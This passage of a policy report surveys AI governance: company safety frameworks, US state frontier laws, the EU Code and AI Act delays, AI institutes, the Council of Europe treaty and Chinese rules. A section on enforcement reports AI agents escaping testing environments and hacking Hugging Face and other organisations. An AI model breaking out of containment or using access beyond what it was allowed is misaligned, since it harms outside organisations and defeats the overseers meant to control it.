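| Governance inside the company | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The gap is widest for governance, where companies could borrow established methods from banks or airlines. Every practice behind the 54% is already in use somewhere in the industry, so the median company could probably do better.

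The scores measure what a company has written down, so a score of 18% does not mean that the company handles risk 18% as well as it should. A careful company with a short document would do badly. The scores also record whether a commitment is present more than how good it is, and deciding how far a phrase meets a criterion takes judgement. SaferAI's benchmark comes from industries that have had decades to learn from accidents, which the study gives as a possible reason for the low marks.

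The changes over time matter more for the timing question. Some revisions made commitments weaker or less specific without a clear justification or a log of the changes. The Seoul text allowed companies to change course but required them to explain why in public, so outsiders can identify these breaches. Several companies also measure risk relative to their competitors. OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, lets it adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. This is a smaller version of the regulatory race described in the first section, between companies instead of states.

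CSIS cites two other assessments with similar results. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 index, only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for dangerous abilities linked to large-scale harm. The Midas Project's tracker gave Anthropic a B− and other leading developers a C or worse.

### How the promises became law

By June 2026, legislators in several places had required developers to write the safety frameworks they had earlier promised. CSIS compared nine texts: six American state bills, the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, the Seoul commitments and a proposal Anthropic wrote for legislators. All nine call for developers to write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, and assess and reduce their models' risks.

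Four of the nine matter most here. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, put the main duties on the largest developers. Illinois approved SB 315 in 2026. The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but the AI Act imposes broadly worded duties on the makers of the most capable models. Companies that sign the Code can use it to show they meet those duties. Meta signed the Seoul commitments but refused to sign the Code.

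| | SB 53 | RAISE | SB 315 | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation | Disclose whether used | Disclose whether used | Required | Required, with two exceptions |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Deadline if lives are in immediate danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, mainly through another EU law |
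| Harm to society, such as mass manipulation | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

The laws differ more in which models they cover. SB 53 and RAISE apply their main duties to models trained with more than 10^26 operations by developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million. The AI Act's threshold for the strictest duties is ten times lower, at 10^25, and the European AI Office can add smaller models that it considers dangerous. CSIS counted three models above the American threshold in May 2026 and around 18 above the European one, using estimates from the research group Epoch AI. Both counts are probably too low because developers now seldom publish how much computation they use in training.

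American and European rules also define a catastrophe differently. The American laws define it as an incident that kills or injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. In Europe, a company must report the death of one person, a serious cybersecurity breach or a violation of fundamental rights. A developer could comply fully with California's law and still have to file several reports with the EU about the same model.

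SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is unclear. Suppose two companies release equally dangerous models with filters that stop 95% of harmful requests. The company that promised 99% has broken its framework and could be fined, while the one that promised "appropriate" safeguards probably hasn't. The law can therefore reward companies for making vaguer commitments. The Code is less vulnerable to this problem because signatories must send the AI Office a framework that meets set criteria.

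### What the laws left out

Much of what legislators first proposed did not become law. California's SB 1047, introduced in February 2024, would have put duties on computing providers and auditors as well as developers, and required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Experts told CSIS that even staunch European supporters of AI safety would have found it too burdensome at the time. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, saying that a law aimed only at the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. SB 53, by the same senator, Scott Wiener, also targets expensive models. An earlier draft would have let the attorney general propose covering smaller developers, subject to the legislature's approval, but the version Newsom signed omitted that clause.

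Mandatory outside audits were the hardest requirement to get adopted. Legislators added them to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed them before the final text. The first version of RAISE also included them, but its sponsors dropped them after fierce industry opposition. The AI Act does not require outside evaluation, and when the Code's drafters added it, companies protested that this went beyond the Act. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the working group on reducing technical risks, replied that companies should not "grade their own homework". The final Code requires outside evaluation unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or the company can't find qualified evaluators.

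Illinois's is the only American law that kept the audit as a firm duty. It also requires auditors to report any non-compliance they find, and they can face penalties themselves. CSIS worries that this will discourage the small independent groups that do most of this work. Virginia and Connecticut have enacted a different model, similar to Ball's proposal for licensed private auditors, in which independent organisations verify developers.

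RAISE also no longer includes a duty not to deploy a model whose risks are too high. Every signatory had promised this in Seoul, but no American state has made it a legal requirement.

### Did early soft law help, or fix a light version?

Supporters of early agreement can point out that SB 53 became law 16 months after Seoul, about half the time governments needed to get from the Vienna Convention to the Montreal Protocol. SB 53, RAISE and the Code all centre on the document that companies had promised in Seoul to publish. A dozen companies had already written one by the time legislators asked for it, so nobody could argue that it was impossible. The Seoul text also spread the practice, since only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had such policies before the summit.

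The convergence also had sources besides the Seoul summit. SB 1047 already required a written safety protocol three months before Seoul. Most of the state bills took their computing threshold from Biden's executive order, which predates Bletchley. CSIS also doubts that the EU exported its rules, and attributes the similarities to the small group of people and companies who worked on all the texts. Bengio publicly supported SB 1047 before he joined the work on the Code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was a vice chair for the Code and co-wrote the report on frontier AI that Newsom commissioned after the veto. If the same people would have met anyway, the Seoul summit probably sped up the convergence and gave it a common format but did not cause it.

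Sceptics of early agreement would say that Seoul fixed a light standard before anyone knew what a good one looked like. The best evidence for this is the treatment of outside audits. The companies had promised only to explain whether outsiders took part, and SB 53 and RAISE ended up with almost the same rule. CSIS also suggests a "lock-in effect", because the other bills quickly moved towards the final version of SB 53.

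But CSIS thinks others copied a Californian statute, so this is a case of one domestic law setting the level for others. The Seoul commitments cannot have been a general ceiling, since the laws dropped their strongest promise, about not deploying, and Illinois went further on audits. Companies opposed compulsory audits in California, New York and Brussels, which explains why the laws are light better than the wording of a voluntary text does. The federal draft that two members of Congress released in June 2026 is built around the same core duties and would also override state laws on AI development for three years. If Congress passed it, the American version would become much harder to strengthen.

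### The network of AI institutes

In their statement of intent at Seoul, the leaders also expressed a "shared ambition" to form a network of the public bodies that test AI models. Britain and the United States had founded the first of these bodies, known as AI safety institutes, around the time of the Bletchley summit. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with members from nine countries and the EU, but not China.

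Its joint tests compare how institutes measure the same model. In the first, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 on academic knowledge, accuracy in answering from a supplied text, and performance in several languages, partly to learn how small differences in method change the results. Japan and Singapore led a second round, which tested two openly available models in ten languages. A third, in 2025, covered AI agents, including whether they leak sensitive information or help with fraud. These were modest exercises on released models, and none decided whether a company could release anything.

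The AI safety institutes' joint work resembles the early work behind the OECD's chemical testing rules, although no institute has to accept another's results. Ministers in Seoul had said they planned to share evaluation data and collaborate on safety testing guidelines. Common guidelines would be the natural next step, because companies could then test once for several governments. The institutes would also need a way to check each other's laboratories, which the OECD took eight years to add.

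Political support for the word "safety" has faded. In 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). At the end of that year, the network also took a new name that refers to measurement and evaluation. The New Delhi text does not mention the network, although governments there took note of a similarly named network of institutions that use AI for science.

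The institutes have gained more from agreements with companies than from the summits. In 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before release, adding to earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. Companies can decline because the framework the White House issued for this access in June is voluntary. Without a legal right of access, an institute can learn a lot from a developer only if the developer cooperates.

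### Plans for Geneva

The summit series has no treaty, no permanent staff and no procedure for revising what governments agreed last time. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026), an assessment published by the Oxford Martin School on 15 July, finds that the informal structure, agendas set by each host and an ad hoc secretariat limit the series' long-term effect. Its co-authors include Bengio and Trager, whose proposal for certifying states appears in the first section. The paper recommends a lasting secretariat, coordinated agendas and two tracks of participation, so that a growing public event does not crowd out technical work on frontier AI.

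Even the Vienna Convention on ozone left governments a secretariat and a date for the next step. By contrast, little has carried over from one AI summit to the next beyond an invitation to meet again. Ministers in Seoul planned thresholds that were due at the Paris summit, but the new host had other priorities and no secretariat was responsible for following up.

A drawback of two tracks is that the smaller group working on frontier risk would probably resemble the ten countries that signed the Seoul declaration, a group that did not include China. Two tracks would also let the richest countries discuss control of the technology among themselves while everybody else discusses access to it. CSIS notes that voices from the Global South were already missing when the frontier AI laws were made.

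Switzerland will host the next summit on 21 and 22 June 2027. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists the summit's theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and its two priorities as prosperity for all and trustworthy, responsible and safe use, which at least returns safety to the agenda. Fabiola Gianotti, the physicist who ran CERN until 2025, is the government's delegate for the summit, and preparatory meetings will be open to companies, researchers and civil society. Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* reports that the United Arab Emirates and Japan have expressed interest in hosting later summits. The Swiss announcement leaves room for new subjects but does not mention shared thresholds for severe risk.

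## The Council of Europe's AI convention

The summit declarations are not binding. While governments were drafting them, the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation behind the Budapest Convention, was negotiating the first binding international treaty on AI. This framework convention deals with AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024 and was still not in force in December 2026.

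In 2020, a preparatory committee proposed a framework convention as one of several options. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Stoyanova, 2025), a legal study of the drafting, lists the committee's three reasons: detailed duties might be premature, states would be more willing to bind themselves to a framework, and rigid rules might obstruct innovation. Governments negotiated the convention from 2022 to March 2024, while the EU was finishing its AI Act.

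When the treaty opened for signature, the AI Act had been in force for five weeks and none of its main duties applied yet. The United States had Biden's executive order and some promises from companies, and Britain, Canada and Japan had no general AI law. Most of the signatories were therefore committing to regulate AI before they had done so at home.

### What the treaty requires

Article 3 of the convention (Council of Europe, 2024) requires a state to apply the whole treaty to its public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, the state must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose, either by applying the treaty's principles to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and can change it at any time. According to the official commentary, the "other appropriate measures"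 can include voluntary ones, so a government could meet a binding duty by relying on company promises like those made in Seoul.

A state does not have to apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security, although those activities must still respect international law. The treaty does not cover national defence. It also excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A frontier model that a company is still training or testing in-house is therefore mostly outside the treaty.

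Articles 7 to 13 set out seven principles: human dignity and autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability, and safe innovation. Nearly all oblige each state to "adopt or maintain measures" towards that principle. Later articles cover remedies, risk assessment and supervision.

Suppose a city's welfare office stops a woman's payments because an AI system flagged her claim as fraudulent. If her country is a party to the convention, officials must document the system and how they use it, because it could significantly affect her rights. If the system made or "substantially informed" the decision, they must give her enough information to contest it. She must also be able to complain to an authority. Article 16 requires the state to have measures for assessing and reducing such a system's risks, including testing before first use "where appropriate". An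 impartial body with adequate powers must oversee compliance. If a bank used similar software to refuse her a loan, her protection would depend on the choice her government made under Article 3. If an intelligence service used it to screen her, the government would not have to apply the treaty.

Stoyanova finds the remedies weaker than they look. Human rights law normally offers a remedy for any interference with a right, but the treaty's safeguards apply only when the effect is "significant", and the treaty does not settle who decides what is significant. States need only "seek to ensure", "as appropriate for the context", that people know when they are dealing with an AI system. The woman in the example might never learn that software had flagged her claim, and so never contest it.

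An inspector could check whether a country had filed its declaration, set up an oversight body and sent the other parties the report due within two years of joining, but could not tell from the text whether its transparency rules were "adequate". The commentary confirms that the negotiators did not intend to create new human rights obligations. The treaty is therefore binding but imprecise, unlike the 1988 Basel accord, which set precise standards that were not binding.

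Stoyanova does defend the treaty's lack of risk classes. The AI Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, but lets some systems in sensitive fields such as asylum escape that label, for example if they perform only "a narrow procedural task". Without such classes, nobody can avoid the treaty's general principles by arguing about the label. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, also counts flexible, technology-neutral principles as a strength, but expects the exemptions for most private activity and for national security to limit the treaty's effect.

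### How the drafts changed

The first draft, from June 2022, was much stricter. The table draws on Stoyanova's comparison of the published versions.

| Subject | First draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Private companies | Covered in the same way as public bodies | Each state chooses how to address their risks |
| Knowing that one is dealing with AI | A right | States "seek to ensure" notice |
| Human review | A right | Procedural safeguards where the effect is significant |
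| Use by public bodies | Needs a legal basis and a check that it is necessary and proportionate | Must be consistent with existing human rights duties |
| Dangerous systems | Levels of risk, with bans at the top | No levels; each state assesses whether it needs a ban |
| Supervision | National authorities, with a procedure that could lead to a ban | Oversight mechanisms of the state's choosing |

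By January 2023, negotiators had removed the risk levels and the means for supervisors to obtain a ban. The July 2023 draft dropped most of the named rights, the proportionality check and direct coverage of companies. In one change that strengthened the text, negotiators added the identification of AI-generated content to the transparency article in December 2023.

Observers mostly blamed the United States, which took part although it is not a member of the Council of Europe. In June 2023 the news site Euractiv reported in *EU's AI ambitions at risk as US pushes to water down* on an American-led push to exclude private companies. The talks stalled over this in January 2024. *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024), a briefing by the law firm Akin Gump, says the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and Britain threatened not to sign if the treaty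 applied to companies. The option in Article 3 settled the dispute. Biometric Update's *NGOs critical of biometrics technology excluded from process* relays a report that Washington had also proposed keeping campaign groups out of the drafting sessions.

These accounts are plausible about companies, but they explain less about the rest, including why the risk levels disappeared. Nobody outside the talks can document the reason. The drafting sessions were confidential, and when Stoyanova asked for the preparatory papers in 2025, the secretariat replied that they were not public. The EU may not have wanted a second list of banned and high-risk uses in a treaty while it was writing its own.

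The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly regretted that the text did not cover public and private actors equally, according to *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* by CAIDP, an American group that took part in the talks as an observer. Campaigners had asked negotiators for equal coverage and no blanket security exemption (ARTICLE 19's *EU AI Convention must not contain rights carve-outs*), but the negotiators granted neither request.

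### Signatures without ratifications

The five governments that had threatened to stay out all signed. The United States, Britain and Israel signed on the first day, and Canada and Japan followed on 11 February 2025, during the Paris summit. By 23 October 2026 none of them had ratified the treaty. It then had 21 signatories and one ratification, according to the Dutch government's Treaty Database entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*.

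The only ratification came from the EU on 15 May 2026, after the European Parliament had approved it by 455 votes to 101 (European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and the EU's does not count toward those three. Once that requirement is met and three months have passed, the treaty enters into force on the first day of the following month. Even if four more ratifications had arrived the day after the October count, it could not have entered into force before 1 February 2027.

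No EU country has signed separately, so the three will probably have to come from the 15 other European signatories, which include Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and Britain.

The EU could ratify easily because it already had the AI Act. It declared that it would apply the treaty's principles to companies through the Act, and the proposal to ratify provided for implementation exclusively through the Act and other existing EU law, so ratification required little or nothing new of European companies. Norway also chose to apply the principles to companies, while Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures". None of the five governments that had fought over how the treaty would apply to companies has declared a choice, though they may wait until they ratify.

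People who want national rules first can argue that the United States insisted on an exemption because it had no AI law for companies and could not promise one. The EU, which was about to have such a law, could accept much more. But the United States probably also preferred not to bind its companies. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI four months after the United States signed the convention, so waiting for American rules to mature would not have produced a stricter text by 2026.

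The treaty covers the main AI producers poorly. The United States has signed but is not bound, and China neither took part in the talks nor signed. A state outside the Council of Europe that did not help negotiate the treaty can join only if all the parties consent.

### The case for a wider framework convention

Supporters of the treaty can answer that framework conventions are meant to start weak. The AI convention's preamble anticipates further instruments on specific issues, and the ozone treaties began with a text that contained even less. But other framework conventions have moved far more slowly than the ozone one. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, by the legal scholars Villalobos and Maas of the Institute for Law & AI, gives the time later agreements took to enter into force after their parent treaties did. The ozone protocol took four months. Under the climate convention, the Kyoto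 Protocol took 11 years and the Paris Agreement 22. Under the biodiversity convention, the Cartagena Protocol took 10 years and the Nagoya Protocol, which covers genetic resources, took 21.

Counting only the first protocol is fairer, since the later ones dealt partly with new questions, but that still gives 10 and 11 years. On that schedule, a first protocol to the AI treaty would not bind anyone until about 2037. States can also ratify a vague parent treaty and refuse to join its protocols, as the United States did when it ratified the climate convention but stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol.

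Villalobos and Maas want a framework convention on AI, but they object that the Council of Europe's text does little about the most advanced models, mostly repeats duties that states already have, and is closed to states that the parties do not invite. They propose a treaty, open to every country, that covers safety, common standards, shared benefits, joint research and emergencies. Where states already agree, it would impose specific duties from the first day, including bans on some highly advanced systems, such as those likely to depart from human intentions or those anyone could easily misuse. On other issues, it would set general aims and list the protocols that members must negotiate, perhaps with deadlines. An institution would check compliance from the start, and countries that broke the rules could lose access to markets or to some of AI's benefits.

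This design tries to avoid a trap that the study describes, in which governments choose a framework when they are deadlocked and the same deadlock then delays the protocols. The 1989 Basel Convention on hazardous waste, which the study cites as a hybrid, supports putting specific duties in the first text. Its detailed rules on shipments took effect in 1992, but negotiators left liability for a later protocol, which was adopted in 1999 and had still not entered into force 25 years later. The Budapest Convention's ready-made list of offences also supports this approach.

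The weak point in Villalobos and Maas's argument is the claim that states already agree on enough. They cite UN resolutions in which all members support "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, but governments can support those goals and still disagree about every ban. The ministers in Seoul wanted common thresholds for severe risk but never produced them. One of the proposed bans would cover advanced systems capable of longer-range planning, and negotiators would have to distinguish those from the AI agents that companies already sell.

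### Do treaties work?

In 2022 Steven Hoffman and colleagues published the broadest test so far of whether treaties achieve their aims, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Hoffman wrote in an article for Democracy Without Borders, which campaigns for global democracy, that the team searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records to find 224 studies that had measured a treaty's effects. Only 82 of these studies, covering 53 treaties, were good and detailed enough for a meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of many studies.

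Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security showed no significant effect in the intended direction, and a few may have done harm, according to co-author Mathieu Poirier in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work*. Of the four design features the team compared (complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement), only enforcement was associated with better results, according to the Global Strategy Lab's *GSL Publishes Groundbreaking Global Legal Epidemiological Research*. Effective treaties seemed to work more by changing what governments regarded as normal than through slow legal processes.

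The AI convention is a human rights treaty with no penalties, so it belongs to the group with the poor record. But researchers usually compare countries that joined a treaty with countries that did not, which can understate its effect when non-members copy it. If members improve by 10 points because of a treaty and outsiders who copy it improve by 8, the comparison shows an effect of only 2. The Budapest Convention, which dozens of non-members have used as a model, would look weaker than it is on such a test. The finding is also limited because effects on trade are easier to measure than effects on dignity.

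The result on enforcement may partly reflect reverse causation, since governments accept penalties most readily in treaties they already intend to keep. It still agrees with the ozone and Basel cases, in which losing access to a market was a real threat. It also supports Villalobos and Maas's case for economic incentives, for which they cite the study.

Defenders of the Council of Europe's treaty put their hopes in its Conference of the Parties, which can recommend how to interpret the text, hear reports and consider amendments. Stoyanova notes that the treaty does not give this body an oversight mandate, although making recommendations arguably involves some oversight. CAIDP welcomed the treaty but called for a comprehensive international monitoring mechanism. The PNAS result on oversight and transparency gives little reason to expect reports alone to change much. The conference cannot meet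 as intended until the treaty is in force, and amendments take effect only once every party has accepted them. Adjustments under the ozone treaties, by contrast, bind even parties that vote against them. A protocol to the AI treaty would not require unanimity, but would bind only the states that ratified it.

The European Court of Human Rights may offer a quicker route. It often uses other Council of Europe treaties to interpret the European Convention on Human Rights, and its judgments bind the states involved. If the woman who lost her benefits took her case there, the judges could use the AI treaty's articles on transparency and remedies to decide what her government owed her. When Stoyanova wrote, the court had not yet ruled on harm from an AI system, and the closest cases concerned mass surveillance and Russia's use of facial recognition. The court has no jurisdiction over the United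 States, Canada or Japan.

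## Domestic AI rules in Europe, the United States and China

The EU could ratify the Council of Europe's treaty easily because it already had the AI Act. The United States and China, which build most of the world's frontier models, have no general AI law. Marietje Schaake said in 2024 that countries with strong AI development must write their own rules first, and no binding international agreement has since prevented them from doing so. By December 2026, the EU could inspect and fine AI developers, but it had postponed many of the Act's other duties. A few American states had passed laws on frontier AI while the president tried to stop them. China had binding rules for public chatbots and was promising more.

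### The AI Act after ChatGPT

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The draft sorted AI by what people use it for. It banned a few uses, put strict duties on "high-risk" ones and left most of the rest alone. The European Commission's *AI Act*, a guide to the law, lists software that sorts job applications, scores exams or rates borrowers as high-risk. A general-purpose model fits badly into this scheme because the same model can sort job applications and write poems.

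France proposed extending the Act to such models in 2022, according to *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025). After OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, the question of whether to regulate them went from a side issue to one of the main disputes. In late 2023 France reversed its position and joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for these models. In a joint paper, the three countries asked for self-regulation so that European companies could "carry our voice and values in the global race of AI". By then France had its own AI developer to protect, Mistral, which had raised €105 million in June 2023. Cédric O, Mistral's co-founder and a former French digital minister, warned that high compliance costs "could kill Mistral".

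Chatham House researchers say French and German lobbying weakened the duties but did not remove them. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of the most capable models must also address risks of large-scale harm, such as cyberattacks or loss of control. The final law was therefore stricter about these models than the 2021 proposal, though looser than it would have been without the race argument.

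The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties were to begin in stages. The first bans applied from February 2025. Duties on general-purpose models applied from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Most of the remaining duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026.

### What the EU postponed, and why

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament approved them on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* took effect on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties would have begun.

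| Duty | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into products, such as surgical robots | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| National test environments for new AI systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |

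The amendments also permanently loosened some duties. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough, but must still take measures to support that understanding. Makers of machinery no longer have to apply the Act directly, and the Commission will instead add AI requirements to the separate law on machines by August 2028. But the EU also banned systems that make fake nude images of real people, after a scandal over xAI's chatbot Grok. The ban applies from December 2026.

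In the regulation's preamble, the legislators say they postponed the high-risk duties because the technical standards for compliance were late, as were the national authorities that would supervise companies. They say keeping the original dates would have raised costs too much. They also gave companies more time to start marking AI-generated content, so that companies could adapt without disrupting the market. They do not attribute any of the new dates to foreign competitors.

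In the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Marilena Raouna, the Cypriot minister who spoke for the member governments, called the law a "decisive step towards a more competitive European Union". The Council traces the drive to simplify the rules to Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness. In the first half of 2025, Sweden's prime minister had called for a pause in the Act's rollout.

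Both explanations probably hold. Companies cannot easily meet unfinished standards, so some delay was hard to avoid. But the Commission had first proposed to tie the delay to the readiness of the standards, with December 2027 as the latest date for the stand-alone systems. Parliament and the member governments chose fixed dates, so the duties will wait until then even if the standards are ready a year earlier. Fixed dates give companies certainty and stop late standards from causing another postponement. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act overregulates, and that the changes are mostly cosmetic and have only given Brussels more time.

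The delay also matters for companies that launch before the new dates. Suppose that in November 2027 one company starts selling software that sorts job applications, and a rival launches a similar product a month later. The first can keep selling to private employers without meeting the high-risk duties as long as it does not significantly change the design. The rival must comply from the start. Software seldom stays unchanged for long, so the advantage should fade, but it gives companies a reason to launch early and limit updates.

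The EU's duties for high-risk AI systems show how long waiting for mature domestic rules could take. The EU enacted them in 2024 after three years of negotiation, and regulators will not apply the first of them until more than six and a half years after the proposal.

### The first enforcement test

The postponement did not affect the rules for general-purpose models, which the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce since 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). The Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The maximum fine is €600 million for a company with €20 billion in yearly turnover, and €15 million for any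 company with turnover below €500 million.

The EU's AI Office has a small staff for supervising general-purpose AI models. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the office added 38 people. Pour Demain, a think tank, has recommended at least 160 people for this work by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The strictest duties also depend on what developers declare about themselves, such as how much computation they used. In an open letter, Pour Demain and other groups ask the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

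European regulators soon faced their first test. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Days later, Anthropic said that its models had hacked three other organisations during tests. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, complained that Europe had responded to the first intrusion with "silence". A Commission official said that the AI Office wanted a "constructive dialogue" with developers, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

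In October the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information, asking how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices since. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or slip to January. A spokesperson would say only that the Commission was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

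The Act may not cover the incidents, because it exempts research and both companies were testing their models when the agents escaped. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Lawyers dispute that reading, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). If the lawyers are right, the EU's strictest AI rules do not cover the testing stage, when the most alarming incidents of 2026 took place.

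### Washington against the states

American AI rules have come from the states, and the federal government has spent much of its effort trying to remove them. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in a large budget bill but dropped the provision. In its AI Action Plan that July, the White House told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI funding, and asked the Federal Communications Commission to look for state laws that interfered with the commission's work.

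A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so Trump's order of December 2025 also worked indirectly. It created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and set out possible limits on federal money for states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House took a more direct approach. Its recommendations to Congress, which CSIS describes as a lean document, call for a light national framework that would preempt, or override, existing and future state AI laws.

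States kept legislating despite the pressure. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in the same month as Trump's order, and Illinois approved its frontier law in 2026. The pressure did win over at least one early supporter of state regulation, Colorado governor Jared Polis, who signed one of the first major state AI laws in 2024 and was backing a federal moratorium by 2025.

American officials cite competition more openly than European ones. At a Washington event in July 2025 called "Winning the AI Race", Trump compared the growth of American electricity supply with China's and then signed an order to speed up environmental permits for data centres. The Action Plan says that AI is "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage".

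The administration's position shifted somewhat in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted its Mythos model because of its hacking ability. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said the government was studying an order under which such models would be released only "after they've been proven safe", which would in effect have been a licensing system. Trump's June order instead set up a voluntary arrangement for companies to give the government early access to their models.

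On 12 June the government issued a binding export control directive that blocked access to Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model, for people who are not US citizens. The directive treated the models as strategic assets to keep from foreigners and set no safety standard that another country could copy. Read literally, it would have shut out a European regulator's staff as well as foreign hackers.

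Congress had passed no frontier AI law by early December 2026. The June draft, which would override state laws for three years, was still a proposal, as was a draft by Anthropic that the press reported in October.

The Democrats then won both chambers of Congress in the November midterm elections. Voter surveys suggest that worries about AI and data centres helped them. Bills not passed before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The new majority has less reason to give Trump a broad preemption law, but it will need his signature, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers, to enact a strict AI law.

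### China's two attempts

China regulated AI-generated content before either the EU or the United States. On 25 November 2022 its internet regulator issued rules on "deep synthesis", meaning software that produces synthetic text, images, audio or video. Providers had to tell users when content was synthetic and label it. Five days later, OpenAI released ChatGPT. Neuillé (2025) argues in *“The Chicken Or The Egg” Of AI Regulation* that the rules were inadequate almost immediately and that even their terminology was obsolete.

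The regulator issued a second set, the interim measures on generative AI services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. Neuillé argues that this shows the danger of regulating first. It could equally show the value of regulating first at home, because China had newer rules in force alongside the dated ones in less than nine months. Changing a treaty that had used the term "deep synthesis" would have required the other parties' consent, as Ball warns. China's speed also depended on a regulator that could act without a parliament, an arrangement few democracies would want to copy.

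The measures cover services offered to the public, so they do little to regulate what a developer does with a model before release. They are still called "interim" after more than three years, and China has no general AI law. The Chinese news site ifeng reported that the country's economic planning agency promised on 3 November 2026 to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. Standards that started at training would fill part of the gap in pre-release regulation, but so far the agency has only promised them.

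China does not fit easily with the idea that competition always loosens rules. Neuillé suggests that governments behind in AI have a motive to regulate early, because they may still hope to set the standards for products even if they cannot lead in making them. This could also explain some of the EU's ambition in 2021. Chatham House, however, describes both Washington and Beijing as pursuing growth and security through AI, with little interest in slowing it.

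### Competition and shocks

Officials in Paris, Berlin, Rome and Washington have cited competition as a reason to loosen or resist AI rules, and ministers in Brussels have cited competitiveness. But four events frightened governments into doing more.

| Event | What governments did | Did it bind developers? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's release | China's measures on generative AI; EU duties on general-purpose models | Yes |
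| Fake nude images from Grok | EU ban on systems that make them | Yes |
| Anthropic's Mythos | American order on early access; export directive | Early access is voluntary; the directive was binding |
| Agents that escaped from tests | EU requests for information under the existing Act | Yes, if the Act covers research |

In Europe, the two forces mostly affected different rules. Worries about competitiveness delayed the duties on ordinary uses such as hiring and lending, while the shocks strengthened the case for rules on the most capable models. Two months after Mythos, Parliament voted for the postponement but left the AI Office's new powers intact. In September, after the summer's hacks, the Commission's president called for pacing frontier models, according to Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026). This was consistent with the Commission's proposal of the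 Omnibus ten months earlier, because the two positions mostly concerned different rules.

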